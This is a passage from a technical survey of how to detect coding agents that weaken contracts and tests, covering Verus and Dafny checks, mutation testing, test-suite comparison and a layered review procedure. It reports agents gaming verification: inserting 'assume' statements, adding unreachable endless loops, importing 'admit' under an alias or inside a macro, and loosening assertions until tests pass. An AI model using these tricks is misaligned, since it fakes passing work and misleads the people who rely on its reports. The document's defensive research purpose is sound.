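An agent can leave the contract alone and still avoid proving anything. Verus's `assume` command makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Di and colleagues describe a function that had to report whether every number in a list was below a limit. Just before the end, a model inserted an `assume` containing the whole postcondition, and Verus accepted the function. Another model put an endless loop before the final line. Nothing after the loop could run, so Verus treated any claim about the result as proved. Verus now requires a justification that each loop ends, which blocks this trick.

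To catch added assumptions, Di and colleagues search both versions for `assume` and similar commands and reject any that are new. A simple word search can miss some of them. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) lists several disguises that its checks reject. An agent can import the command `admit`, which accepts the current claim without proof, under the name `shh`. It can also hide an assumption inside a macro, which is shorthand that the compiler expands later.

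These searches compare the new version with the old because some assumptions are legitimate. A program may have to rely on facts about hardware or an outside library that Verus can't check. But this means a program can pass while relying on many old assumptions, so a result of "no errors" means little without the number of assumptions. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude write a Verus specification and proof for a linked list. Verus verified 45 items in the final version and reported no errors, but the proof still contained 11 assumptions, down from 75 earlier in the work. All 11 concerned how the chain of links in memory corresponded to the sequence of items it was meant to represent, which is a large part of what makes a list correct.

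### Keeping the contract where the agent can't change it

Strelbytska and colleagues had agents prove properties of distributed systems, using specifications translated into Verus from TLA+, an older modelling language. They checked the agents' work with lynette, a tool from earlier research on Verus. It requires every function's signature, contract and executable code to stay the same, along with the definitions that the contracts use. The agent may add proofs and definitions but may not delete anything.

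An agent with full control of its machine could bypass the check, so the system also limits what the proving agent can access. It runs the proving agent, a reviewing agent and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper under three separate user accounts. The proving agent works on its own copy of the project and asks the gatekeeper to merge each result. The gatekeeper merges a result only if that exact version has passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing agent has accepted it. It records every verdict in a signed log that the proving agent can read but not alter.

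Their benchmark uses a simpler arrangement. Each file has a fixed library at the top, the specification in the middle and an empty proof at the end. The model returns only the proof, and a script attaches it to the original library and specification before running Verus. This removes the need to detect edits to the specification, because they would never reach Verus.

This works well when the requirement is already fixed, as do the read-only tests in *ImpossibleBench*. A firm could apply it to ordinary code by keeping the approved contracts in a protected folder and restoring them before each verification. When the firm changes a price, someone with access to that folder has to update the contract.

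### How much a single contract determines

When an agent writes the first contract for a function, there is no earlier version to protect or compare, but we can still ask how many outputs the contract permits for each input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a contract strong if it permits exactly one output for every input it covers, and weak if it permits more than one for at least one input. The original pricing contract is weak because it permits any of four prices for class 0.

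The tool first tries to prove that a contract is strong. It writes a small piece of code that calls the function twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the contract to reason about each call, so the proof can't rely on the function's code. The proof would fail for the pricing contract, because for class 0 the contract would allow one call to return 0 and the other to return 3.

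If the proof fails, the contract may be weak, or Dafny may be unable to finish the proof without help. DafnyCert then looks for direct evidence of weakness. It makes mutants of the function, keeps those that Dafny verifies against the same contract, and runs them and the original on many generated inputs. If a mutant and the original return different outputs for the same input, the contract permits both outputs.

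One example is a function that takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the greatest distance a person can climb in one step, and returns the smallest number of new rungs needed. The contract's only requirement for the result is that it isn't negative. DafnyCert replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it.

To show the difference, DafnyCert supplied a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The gap from the floor is 463, so the original function computes (463 − 1) / 1 = 462 new rungs. The replacement returns 0, which would leave the rung out of reach. Both programs have a valid proof of correctness. VeriEquivBench, the benchmark that contains this function, had labelled the contract strong.

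Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 functions from two benchmarks. It settled 91.3% of them automatically, either by proving the contract strong or by showing it was weak with a second program and an input that anyone can rerun. A language-model agent handled the rest, except for four that the researchers did by hand. A single program validated every result. Only 587 of the contracts were strong.

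DafnyCert's results contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' labels. The labels in VeriEquivBench record the step at which a language model produced each contract, either when asked for a strong one or later. In its single-function files, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong were weak. Human annotators labelled the other benchmark much more accurately, but in 19 of the 20 cases where DafnyCert contradicted them, they too had labelled a weak contract strong. People can find a contract reasonable without noticing what it leaves out.

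In a sample of 491 functions, replacing the whole body with default values exposed 68.7% of the weak contracts. A reviewer with time for only one check could use this one, because a contract needs work if a function that does nothing useful still verifies against it.

Professionally verified systems have similar gaps. Silva and colleagues describe a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. In that study, researchers turned off the code that filtered out repeated requests, and the system still verified.

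### Strength in itself and strength against an earlier version

DafnyCert's labels describe one contract at a time, so they are a poor substitute for comparing two versions. The table shows four edits to the pricing contract. In all four, class 1 costs 2.

| Old contract | New contract | Label before and after | New contract against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 open, class 2 costs 3 | Class 0 open, class 2 costs anything but 0 | weak, weak | weaker |
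| Class 0 open, class 2 costs 3 | Class 0 costs 0, class 2 costs 3 | weak, strong | stronger |
| Class 0 costs 0, class 2 costs 3 | Class 0 costs 0, class 2 costs 2 | strong, strong | incomparable |
| Class 0 costs 0, class 2 costs 3 | Class 0 costs 0, class 2 costs anything but 0 | strong, weak | weaker |

In the first row, the edit weakens a contract that was already weak, so the label doesn't change. In the third row, the new contract is as precise as the old one but requires a different price. Only the last row gives a useful warning. If the precondition stays the same, a change from strong to weak always means the new contract permits something the old one ruled out.

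A weak contract is often intentional. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that shrinks a box, with a contract that specifies the new width but not the height. The only caller reads the width, so a stricter contract would be harder to prove without helping anyone. If a firm rejected every contract that DafnyCert flags as weak, it would push its agents to specify details the firm hasn't decided, such as the price of class 0. A strong contract can also be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one in the human-labelled benchmark that determined a single result for every input, but not the result the task required.

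The method behind the labels could be more useful for checking edits than the labels themselves. A tool could look for a mutant that meets the new contract and breaks the old one, instead of one that behaves differently from the original function. Suppose the ladder contract had once required the exact number of rungs, and an agent loosened it to "not negative". The function that always returns 0 verifies against the new contract, and the rung at height 463 shows that it violates the old one. This would give a reviewer the concrete counterexample that VerusEval often lacks, and it would cover functions on arrays that JUDGE can't compare. Silva and colleagues haven't tried this, and a search that finds no such mutant wouldn't prove that the edit was safe.

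### Contracts that pass because nothing can fail

A contract is vacuous if no input can satisfy its precondition. The verifier then has no cases to check, and every program passes. A refinement check flags an edit that makes a contract vacuous, but it misses contracts that were already vacuous, and it can't check new ones because they have no old version to compare with.

DafnyCert tests for this by adding the claim "false" at the end of the code that makes the two calls. Dafny can prove "false" only if no execution reaches that point, so a successful proof means something is wrong. Charalambous and colleagues use a similar probe in ESBMC and report a vacuous proof as inconclusive. Wang and colleagues use Verus to try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. Among the files Verus had accepted, about 0.1% had a precondition that was always false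 and 1.4% had a postcondition that was always true.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss a vacuous contract, because Dafny may fail to prove "false" even when it follows from the precondition. Finding one input that meets the precondition shows that the contract isn't vacuous. For the pricing function, w = 1 is such an input.

A verifier also catches contradictory postconditions that a refinement check accepts. No function can meet them, so verification fails. If a program verifies, always terminates and makes no unproved assumptions, that is evidence that its postcondition can be met whenever the precondition holds.

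A specification can also have many valid inputs and still never reach the situation it is meant to rule out. Strelbytska and colleagues found this in a public model of a protocol that lets a group of computers elect a leader. The proving agent had to prove that two computers can never be leaders in the same election. It first claimed this was false and offered a ten-step counterexample. The reviewing agent found that the first step was impossible and sent the counterexample back, and the proving agent then proved the property.

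The proof was correct, but it relied on a mistake in the model. To become a candidate, a computer had to add one message to a shared set and remove another in a single step, and the model's descriptions of these two changes contradicted each other. In any group of two or more, no computer could become a candidate, so there could never be two leaders. Every check for edits would have passed, because the agent hadn't changed the specification. The model's author had also included the property that a computer eventually becomes leader, and in groups of three or more, every run of the model violated it.

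## Applying the checks to ordinary test suites

Most projects have tests but no contracts, so contract tools such as JUDGE and DafnyCert have nothing to compare. Developers can still check an agent's edits to an ordinary test suite. The simplest check, running the old tests on the new program, needs no new tool. Comparing the old and new assertions requires a parser and some rules, and running both suites on mutants can take hours of computing time.

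### Running the old tests on the new program

The firm saves a copy of its test suite before the agent starts and runs that copy on the finished program. Each failure shows that the program doesn't meet a requirement in the original suite. Suppose the agent leaves the faulty pricing function alone and changes the assertion price(2) = 3 to price(2) ≠ 0. The edited suite passes, but the saved assertion fails, and someone has to either find an authorised change that explains the failure or send the work back.

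The failure also proves that the new suite doesn't refine the old one, because the agent's program passes the new suite and fails the old one.

The saved copy of the test suite has to include the fixtures, mocks, snapshots, helper functions and the settings that determine which tests run. Otherwise the old assertions would run on the agent's new test data, a combination that neither version of the suite contained.

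If the new program passes every old test, it still behaves as those tests require, but the new suite may still be weaker, since the agent could have repaired the function and also loosened the assertion. The firm can then keep the old tests and add the agent's new ones. Any program that passes the combined suite also passes the old one, so the firm knows that the combined suite refines the old one without comparing assertions. The old and new tests are also consistent with each other, because the new program passes both.

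Running the new tests on the old program gives more information. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) runs the old and new tests on both the old and new code to sort test edits from 152 Java projects. The table shows the same four runs for the class 2 test.

| What happened | Old test, old program | Old test, new program | New test, old program | New test, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
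| Agent repairs the function and keeps the test | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Firm lowers the price to 2, and agent updates both | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Agent breaks the price by accident and copies 2 into the test | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Firm lowered the price earlier, and agent updates the outdated test | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Agent loosens the test to hide a fault | fails | fails | passes | passes |

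The second and third rows are identical, and so are the last two. In each pair, one edit is legitimate and the other isn't, so rerunning the tests can't replace a record of what the firm decided.

*TestEvo-Bench* counts an updated test as successful if it passes on the new program and fails on the old one. The best agent achieved this on 74.6% of the update tasks. A test can meet this standard and still be too loose. If the firm lowers the price from 3 to 2, for example, the assertion price(2) ≠ 3 succeeds, but it would also accept a price of 0. The benchmark also reports mutation scores, which can expose such tests.

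### How much the old tests cover

Existing tests protect only the behaviour they check. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found that projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines changed in agents' merged pull requests in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

These figures overstate the protection, since a test can run a line without checking its result. They also come from only 44 projects, 10 of 14 in Java and 34 of 55 in Python, because the researchers couldn't build and measure the rest. That difficulty is also a problem for any check that has to run tests.

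One remedy is to write more tests for the old program when a change arrives. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that does this for risky changes:

1. A language model reads the change and lists ways in which an attempt to make it could go wrong.
2. The system turns each risk into a mutant of the old program.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old program and fail on the mutant.
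4. It runs those tests on the changed program and keeps any that fail.

The system found at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes it tested. Meta's existing test generators, which don't look at the change, found one for 1.6% to 3.6%.

When a generated test fails, it shows that the program's behaviour changed, but the old behaviour may never have been required. The parcel suite doesn't specify a price for class 0. If the old program charged 1 and the new one charges 2, a generated test expecting 1 will fail even though the firm never chose either price. It makes sense to ask the firm what the price should be.

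### Comparing assertions in the syntax tree

A parser turns a program's text into a syntax tree, which shows how the program's parts fit together. A checker can use the tree to reduce each assertion to a short record of the call, the comparison and the expected value. For the second pricing assertion, the record changes from "price(2), equals, 3" to "price(2), differs from, 0". A simple rule can then report a weakening, because the new assertion accepts 3 and every other price except 0.

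The records need some cleaning up before they are compared. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares mocks written by models and agents with reference versions in this way. It treats commands with the same effect as one command and traces variables to their types, so that a new variable name doesn't count as a difference. For an assertion about a mock, the record includes how many times the program must call the mock.

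In one of their cases, from the monitoring system Zipkin, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function that returns a database's version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that required one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once". The test passed, but it could no longer detect a third, unnecessary call. A checker can find this weakening from the text alone, because "at least once" permits every number of calls that "exactly two" permits and many more.

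Comparing assertions misses changes to the rest of the test. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sniffy, a Java tool. A test switched a setting off and then asserted that it was off. When the developers renamed the method that changes the setting, an automated repair tool called ReAccept deleted the line that called the method. The assertion stayed the same, but the test no longer checked that the method worked.

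The comparison is therefore useful mainly for clearing edits that only add assertions and flagging those that plainly loosen one. Edits to fixtures, mocks, helper functions or any other code that runs before an assertion need a different check.

### Comparing kill sets

A suite's kill set contains the mutants it rejects. If the old suite rejects a mutant and the new suite accepts it, the new suite doesn't refine the old one. Running the old suite on the agent's program applies the same check to a single program, and mutants provide more programs.

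Suppose the correct pricing function charges 0, 2 and 3 for the three classes. An agent changes the assertion price(2) = 3 to price(2) > 1 and adds price(0) < 3. The table shows the results of running the original and edited suites on ten mutants.

| Mutant | Prices for classes 0, 1 and 2 | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 | rejects | rejects |
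| 3 | 0, 3, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 4 | 0, 2, 0 | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | 0, 2, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| 6 | 0, 3, 2 | rejects | rejects |
| 7 | 0, 0, 0 | rejects | rejects |
| 8 | 0, 2, 2 | rejects | accepts |
| 9 | 3, 2, 3 | accepts | rejects |
| 10 | 1, 2, 3 | accepts | accepts |

The old suite kills mutants 1 to 8, and the new one kills 1 to 7 and 9. Both reject eight of the ten mutants, a mutation score of 80%, so a firm that watched only the score would see no change. The new suite accepts mutant 8, a program that undercharges for heavy parcels, so it has dropped a requirement, and the reviewer has a concrete example of what it now allows. It also rejects mutant 9, which the old suite accepted, so it has gained a requirement and the two suites are incomparable.

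If the tool had never produced mutant 8, the new suite would have looked strictly stronger, because it would have killed every mutant that the old one killed and one more. Failing to find a mutant that only the old suite kills doesn't prove that the new suite is at least as strong, however many mutants the checker tries.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can reject them. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5–20% of mutants are of this kind. They lower a mutation score unfairly, but they can't cause a false alarm in this comparison, because the checker considers only mutants that the old suite rejects. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out the same advantage in a Meta system that keeps a test only if it rejects a mutant.

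If the firm authorises a lower price for class 2, the old assertion price(2) = 3 rejects the correct new program and nearly all of its mutants. The checker should leave that assertion out and compare the remaining old tests with the new suite. It should also check that the new suite rejects programs that get the new price wrong.

### Finding the mutant that matters

Ordinary tools create mutants by rule, such as replacing + with −, and most of these mutants are easy to catch. A language model can instead target a particular gap in the tests. Kiele and colleagues gave models a small Python function with its tests and asked for a subtle fault that the tests would miss. They ran a much larger hidden set of tests to confirm that the fault was real.

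On one benchmark, 87.7% of the attempts produced a real fault that passed the visible tests. The rate was 12.2% when the models couldn't see the tests and 4.4% for mutmut, a rule-based tool. On a second benchmark, the three rates were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%.

Kiele and colleagues' method is close to what a check on edited tests needs. The edited suite would replace the visible tests, and the old suite would replace the hidden ones. The model's task should also be easier, because it can be given both suites and prompted for a program that passes the edited suite and fails the old one. Running both suites on the program would show whether the model succeeded. However, Kiele and colleagues tested the method only on short functions and didn't try it on edited tests.

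### Repeated repair and weaker assertions

There is now fairly good evidence that letting a model repair a test until it passes can produce weaker assertions. In *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap*, Li, Yu and Yuan (2026) studied ChatAssert, a system that asks a model for a missing assertion, runs the test and requests a repair if it fails.

In one case, the correct assertion required a count of 1 for a stored key. The model's first attempt failed because it used the wrong key. The model then required only that the count be above zero, which failed for the same reason. Instead of fixing the key, it finally required only that the object doing the counting exist, and the test passed.

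Li and colleagues compared ChatAssert with a single request to the same model on 500 tests from 38 Java projects. The last two columns show mutants killed as a percentage of the number that the developers' own assertions kill, using only the tests that every method passed.

| Model | Tests passed, one request | Tests passed, with repair | Mutants killed, one request | Mutants killed, with repair |
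|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 55.0% | 68.4% | 92.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 73.2% | 91.7% | 86.3% |

The score understates the loss. Even an assertion that is always true scores about 40%, because a mutant can crash the test before the assertion runs. Measured from that baseline, repair removes about a tenth of what the assertions contribute. The score also counts how many mutants the tests kill but not which ones, so it could hide a swap like the one between mutants 8 and 9.

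The repair loop may not account for the whole drop, because ChatAssert also differs from a single request in other ways. But assertions that first passed in later rounds also tended to be weaker, as one would expect if repair were the cause. Li and colleagues got better results by giving the model more relevant code and letting it look up chosen values from the running program before it wrote the assertion. With this approach and no repair, GPT-5-mini passed 88.2% of the tests and killed 92.8% on the same measure.

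Ning and colleagues measured the share of mutants killed by a reference suite that a generated suite also killed, using only generated suites that passed. On Java, three agents running on DeepSeek-v4-pro scored between 60.0% and 70.7%, and the same model without an agent scored 68.9%. GPT-5.5 without an agent scored 90.8%, so most of the gap between it and the agents seems to come from the difference in models.

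The Python results are better evidence that the agents' way of working does harm. DeepSeek alone scored 97.5%, while the agents using it scored between 69.9% and 89.8%. Some of this gap could still be a selection effect, since the agents and the model alone didn't pass the same set of tasks. Extending the time limit from five minutes to ten let more suites pass, but their mocks didn't match the reference versions any better.

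Both studies had models write new assertions or mocks, so neither measures how often agents weaken existing tests. But they show that a passing result is a poor guide for a repair loop.

### Using mutants to guide a test update

Mutants can improve the feedback in that loop. Tian and colleagues' system updates an outdated test, runs it on mutants of the method it tests, and tells the model which mutants survived. On 571 outdated tests, the updated versions that passed killed 72.4% of the mutants, compared with 62.1% for the best earlier tool. Without the mutant feedback, the system's figure fell to 65.9%.

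Branch coverage, the share of a program's decisions that the tests exercise, rose from 63.4% to 66.9% when the researchers removed the mutant feedback, even though the tests became weaker. A rule that requires coverage not to fall would therefore miss the loss.

This guidance assumes that the new program is right. If the pricing function wrongly charges 2 for class 2, a mutant that charges 3 is the correct program. The system still treats the mutant as a fault and prompts the model for an assertion that rejects it, such as price(2) = 2. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a failing test may mean the program is wrong, and leave that to the developers who review the change. A firm that uses mutants to strengthen updated tests should still run the old suite first.

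### What mutation testing costs

The time needed is roughly the number of mutants times the length of each test run. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) reports times for 13 open-source projects. The median was 5.6 minutes, but a few very slow projects, the worst taking nearly eight hours, raised the average to 67 minutes. Each mutant took about 25 seconds, so running one suite on 20 mutants would take a little over eight minutes.

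Formal contracts don't make this cheaper, because a verifier has to check each mutant. *MutDafny* (2025) needed 22 minutes for an average Dafny file.

Mutating all the code in a very large codebase is infeasible. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google had two billion lines of code and ran more than 500 million tests a day. Google's system therefore mutates only the lines in a proposed change and discards mutants that developers are unlikely to care about. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) adds that the system creates one mutant per line and shows the surviving mutants to the author and reviewers. Those totals are five years old, but mutation testing still takes more computation as the code and the number of tests grow.

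Meta has reduced the number of mutants even further. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had a language model write faults related to privacy. The system produced 9,095 mutants for 10,795 classes, fewer than one per class, and generated 571 tests from them. During trials for Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of its proposed tests.

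Google's shortcut of mutating only changed lines must be adapted for edited tests. If an agent loosens the test for class 2 without touching the pricing function, no line of the program has changed, so the system would create no mutants. A checker for test edits should mutate the code that the edited tests run.

The checker can also save a lot of work by first running the old versions of edited and deleted tests, then dropping every mutant that passes all of them. Unchanged tests belong to both suites, so only those old versions can reveal a lost mutant. In the system of Tian and colleagues, which mutates one method at a time, mutation took about 6 of the 42 seconds spent on each test with GPT-4.1, and the whole update cost about six cents.

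### Interface checks that already run at scale

Many projects already run a limited form of refinement check on their interfaces. Developers often describe a web service's messages in JSON Schema, a notation for the fields a message may contain and the values each may take. Each schema defines a set of valid messages, so a checker can test whether one schema's set contains another's.

The direction of the schema check depends on who sends the message. For a response, the old schema must accept every message that the new one accepts, so that callers never receive a message they didn't expect. For a request, the new schema must accept every message that the old one did. These are Liskov and Wing's postcondition and precondition rules applied to messages.

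Suppose the pricing service accepts a class from 0 to 2 and returns a price from 0 to 3. A containment check catches an agent that narrows the request schema to classes 0 and 1, or widens the response schema to allow a price of 4. It can't catch a service that returns a price of 2 for class 2 when the correct price is 3, because both prices fit the response schema. The two schemas are separate, so neither can specify which price belongs to which class.

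Compatibility checkers for program libraries compare names and types. For instance, japicmp reports methods that were removed or changed between two versions of a Java library, and Buf runs similar checks on Protocol Buffers, a format that services use to exchange data. These checks never run the program, which makes them fast but means they would accept a pricing function that always returns 0.

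The checks can also raise false alarms. If a response schema forbids unlisted fields, adding a "currency" field makes the new schema accept messages that the old one rejected. Most callers would ignore the extra field, but a strict one might fail, and the schemas don't show which callers exist.

A firm should compare the interface with a copy that the agent can't edit. This is a good first check because it finds renamed methods and changed arguments before anyone tries to run the old tests.

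### Where the checks break down

Changed interfaces are the biggest obstacle to running old tests. Of the 571 outdated tests that Tian and colleagues collected, 401 no longer compiled with the new code, and only 155 compiled but failed. A test that doesn't compile can't show whether the program meets its specification.

An adapter can often solve this. If price(2) has become price(2, "UK"), the firm can write a small function with the old name that calls the new one with "UK". The old tests then run again. Like any translation between two versions, the adapter needs approval from someone other than the agent.

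Flaky tests cause false failures, which are likely in a large suite. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The checker should therefore repeat each failing test several times and also run it on the old program. If the test fails intermittently there too, the agent's change may not be the cause. Checks that use mutants need the same precaution, since a flaky test can appear to kill a mutant.

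A one-line edit to a shared fixture can take a lot of work to examine. If hundreds of tests use one sample parcel, changing its weight class affects them all. Running the old tests with the old fixture works as a check unless the new program can no longer load that fixture.

Some requirements are hard to test formally. For example, a firm may want its price page to be easy to read on a phone. A test can compare the page with a saved screenshot, but almost every deliberate redesign will break that test. Authorising each failure would waste time, so a person should look at the page instead.

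A solver may also run out of time on a complicated assertion. The checker must not treat a timeout as a pass, because an agent could then get a weakening past it by writing an assertion that is hard to analyse.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate check will flag mostly legitimate edits if weakening is rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 test edits, of which 20 are unjustified weakenings, and a check catches 80% of the weakenings but wrongly flags 6% of the other 980 edits. It catches 16 weakenings, misses four, and raises about 59 false alarms. Roughly one in five of the 75 or so flagged edits is a real weakening.

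These numbers are invented for illustration, and so are the variations in the table.

| Weakenings in 1,000 edits | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Edits flagged | Real weakenings among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 6% | 75 | 16 (21%) |
| 20 | 95% | 6% | 78 | 19 (24%) |
| 20 | 80% | 2% | 36 | 16 (44%) |
| 100 | 80% | 6% | 134 | 80 (60%) |

Reducing false alarms changes the reviewer's experience a lot, but catching more weakenings barely affects it. Better mutants alone won't reduce false alarms enough, because authorised changes also remove guarantees. To eliminate most of these false alarms, the checker needs a record of authorised changes.

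Meta's experience is similar to that in the first row. Becker and colleagues sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the changes (19.5%) were faults, and four would have caused serious failures. The engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. These alerts were about program changes, and the system had already selected risky changes and filtered the results, so the rate for test edits could be quite different.

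Reviewing 75 flagged edits at five minutes each would take a little over six hours. That seems reasonable for finding 16 weakenings, provided that the reviewer stays attentive after a run of false alarms. Automated filters can help, and at Meta they cut human review by about 70%. A similar reduction here would leave about 22 edits to review, but the filter would be useful only if those edits included nearly all of the 16 weakenings.

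A firm can measure its catch rate by planting weakened tests and counting how many the check finds. This is more practical than inspecting edits that passed. In the example, only four of the 925 edits that pass are weakenings, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none.

### A layered procedure

Before the agent starts, the firm saves copies of its tests, fixtures, test settings and interface descriptions where the agent can't change them. It also records any authorised change, along with the inputs affected and the new requirement. If the task is a narrow repair, making the tests read-only is simpler and removes the need to compare them later. Otherwise, the firm runs the checks in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

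1. **Compare the interfaces.** Block a change that breaks existing callers unless the firm has authorised it. For an authorised change, a person approves the adapter that lets the old tests run.
2. **Run the saved tests on the new program.** Repeat any failures. Block the work if a repeatable failure has no authorised change behind it. If there is one, retire the outdated assertion and require a new one that enforces the new requirement. Where the requirement exists only in prose, a tool such as SpecGuard can help to check the new assertion. Send tests that still can't run, or that fail only sometimes, to a person.
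3. **Compare the edited tests with the saved ones.** Pass edits that only add checks. If the agent loosened or removed a check that the new program still passes, restore the old version. If the agent reports that the old check was flaky or enforced an accidental detail, send the edit to a person.
4. **Run mutants where the text can't settle the matter.** This applies mainly to fixtures, mocks and helper functions. Block the edit if a mutant reveals a lost promise outside the authorised change. If none does, pass edits in low-risk code and send those that affect payments, security or stored data to a person.
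5. **Send every remaining "unknown" to a person.** This includes solver timeouts and requirements that no test expresses well.

The reviewer should receive the old and new assertions, any mutant on which their results differ, and the authorised change the agent relied on. The table shows how the procedure treats some edits to the pricing tests.

| Edit | Decision |
|---|---|
| Agent repairs the function and adds a test for class 1 | passes |
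| Function still charges 2 for class 2, and the test now requires price(2) ≠ 0 | blocked, because the saved test fails without authorisation |
| Agent repairs the function, but the test now requires price(2) ≠ 0 | the repair passes, and the checker restores price(2) = 3 |
| Firm lowers the class 2 price to 2, and the test now requires price(2) = 2 | passes |
| Firm lowers the class 2 price to 2, and the agent deletes the test | blocked, because no test enforces the new price |
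| price(2) becomes price(2, "UK") for an authorised expansion abroad | a person approves the adapter, and the other checks continue |
| A time limit rises from 50 milliseconds to one second because the test is flaky | goes to a person |
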